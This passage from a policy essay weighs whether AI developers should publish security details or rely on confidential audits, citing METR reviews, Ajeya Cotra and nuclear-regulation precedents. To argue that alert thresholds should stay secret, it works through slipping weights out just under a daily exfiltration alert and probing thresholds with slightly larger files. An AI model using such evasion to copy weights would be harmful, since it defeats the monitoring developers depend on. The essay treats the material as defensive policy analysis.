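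METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

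*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that for the related study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers knew that something important was missing, but they couldn't check the reasoning. By contrast, METR had studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

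### Publishing details

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that companies' safety claims are currently too general for anyone to verify or disprove, so publishing more evidence matters more than checking the claims. Cotra adds that competitors learn from each other mainly through what they publish, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. With more published evidence, outside scientists, who gain less from fast development, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators and notice if a company had hired a friendly one.

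Cotra's argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, but much of it also applies to the risk from insiders. If one developer published how many minutes its engineers lose to two-party authorisation each week, other developers would find the practice easier to adopt.

The argument against publication is that it helps attackers plan. Its strength depends on which details are published. A thief who learns that a second person must approve each request gains little, because he still has to fool that person. But if a company published that its software raises an alert when someone sends out more than five gigabytes in a day, a thief could send 4.9 gigabytes a day and have a 500-gigabyte copy of the weights in about 102 days. Alert thresholds, the locations of decoy files and the names of approvers should stay secret.

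Secrecy is also less useful against insiders than against outsiders. An engineer who requests access to weights every month knows how approval works and probably knows which colleague approves requests without reading the reasons. She may not know the alert thresholds, but she can learn a good deal about them by sending slightly larger files and seeing whether anyone responds. Publishing a description of the approval process therefore helps outsiders most. These include customers, regulators and rival companies' security teams, but also hackers, who could use it to write a more convincing fake request.

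The public could learn a lot from some figures that would not help thieves much, such as the share of staff with standing access to model weights, the share of access requests that approvers refuse, and the median time between a resignation and the removal of access. Companies could also publish the results of failed door tests after repairing the doors. None of the leading developers seems to publish such figures regularly. They may fear that journalists would use the figures to rank them, or that plaintiffs would use figures from a bad year against them in court.

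### Confidential audit

In a confidential audit, an outside team sees the secret details and publishes its judgement of them. California's law is compatible with such audits. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An auditor or a court could later compare the published and full versions.

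An audit of insider controls should include tests that staff don't expect. The auditors could interview both people behind a random sample of approvals, file a few badly justified requests and see who approves them, and check whether former employees' accounts still work. They could also send people to the doors with borrowed badges. If 60 attempts all failed, the auditors could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of such attempts succeed, since at a 5% success rate there would be only about a 5% chance of 60 failures in a row:

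0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

They could publish that result without revealing where the doors are or what kind of reader they have.

The public would still have to trust the auditors, so it matters a great deal whether the company can veto the report, whether it chooses which logs the auditors read, and whether the auditors can disclose that it cut something important. METR obtained better terms on redaction within a few weeks, but Anthropic agreed to those terms and could decline to renew them.

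The small size of outside review teams is another problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same kind of access as employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would do the same. Both views can be right, because six people can investigate a few questions well but can't assure anyone that the rest of the company is in order. METR's researchers also specialise in AI models, and testing doors and interviewing guards takes other skills.

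Auditors who know the weaknesses of several developers are attractive targets for spies, so an auditing organisation needs its own vetting, access lists and secure rooms. A developer has good reason to ask about these measures before sharing its files with auditors.

Governments already run confidential checks in other dangerous industries, and RAND has studied nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators' enforcement of security standards as a source of possible models for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires background investigations and continuing behavioural observation of people with unescorted access to power plants. At least every three years, it tests each plant's guards with a mock attack. It keeps the details of any weakness secret and reports to Congress in general terms.

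The commission can order plant owners to fix the problems it finds, and they can't veto its findings. But that system took decades to build, and such systems can also disappear. The US programme for securing high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it, and the government lost its authority to inspect the sites or check their staff against its list of suspected terrorists.
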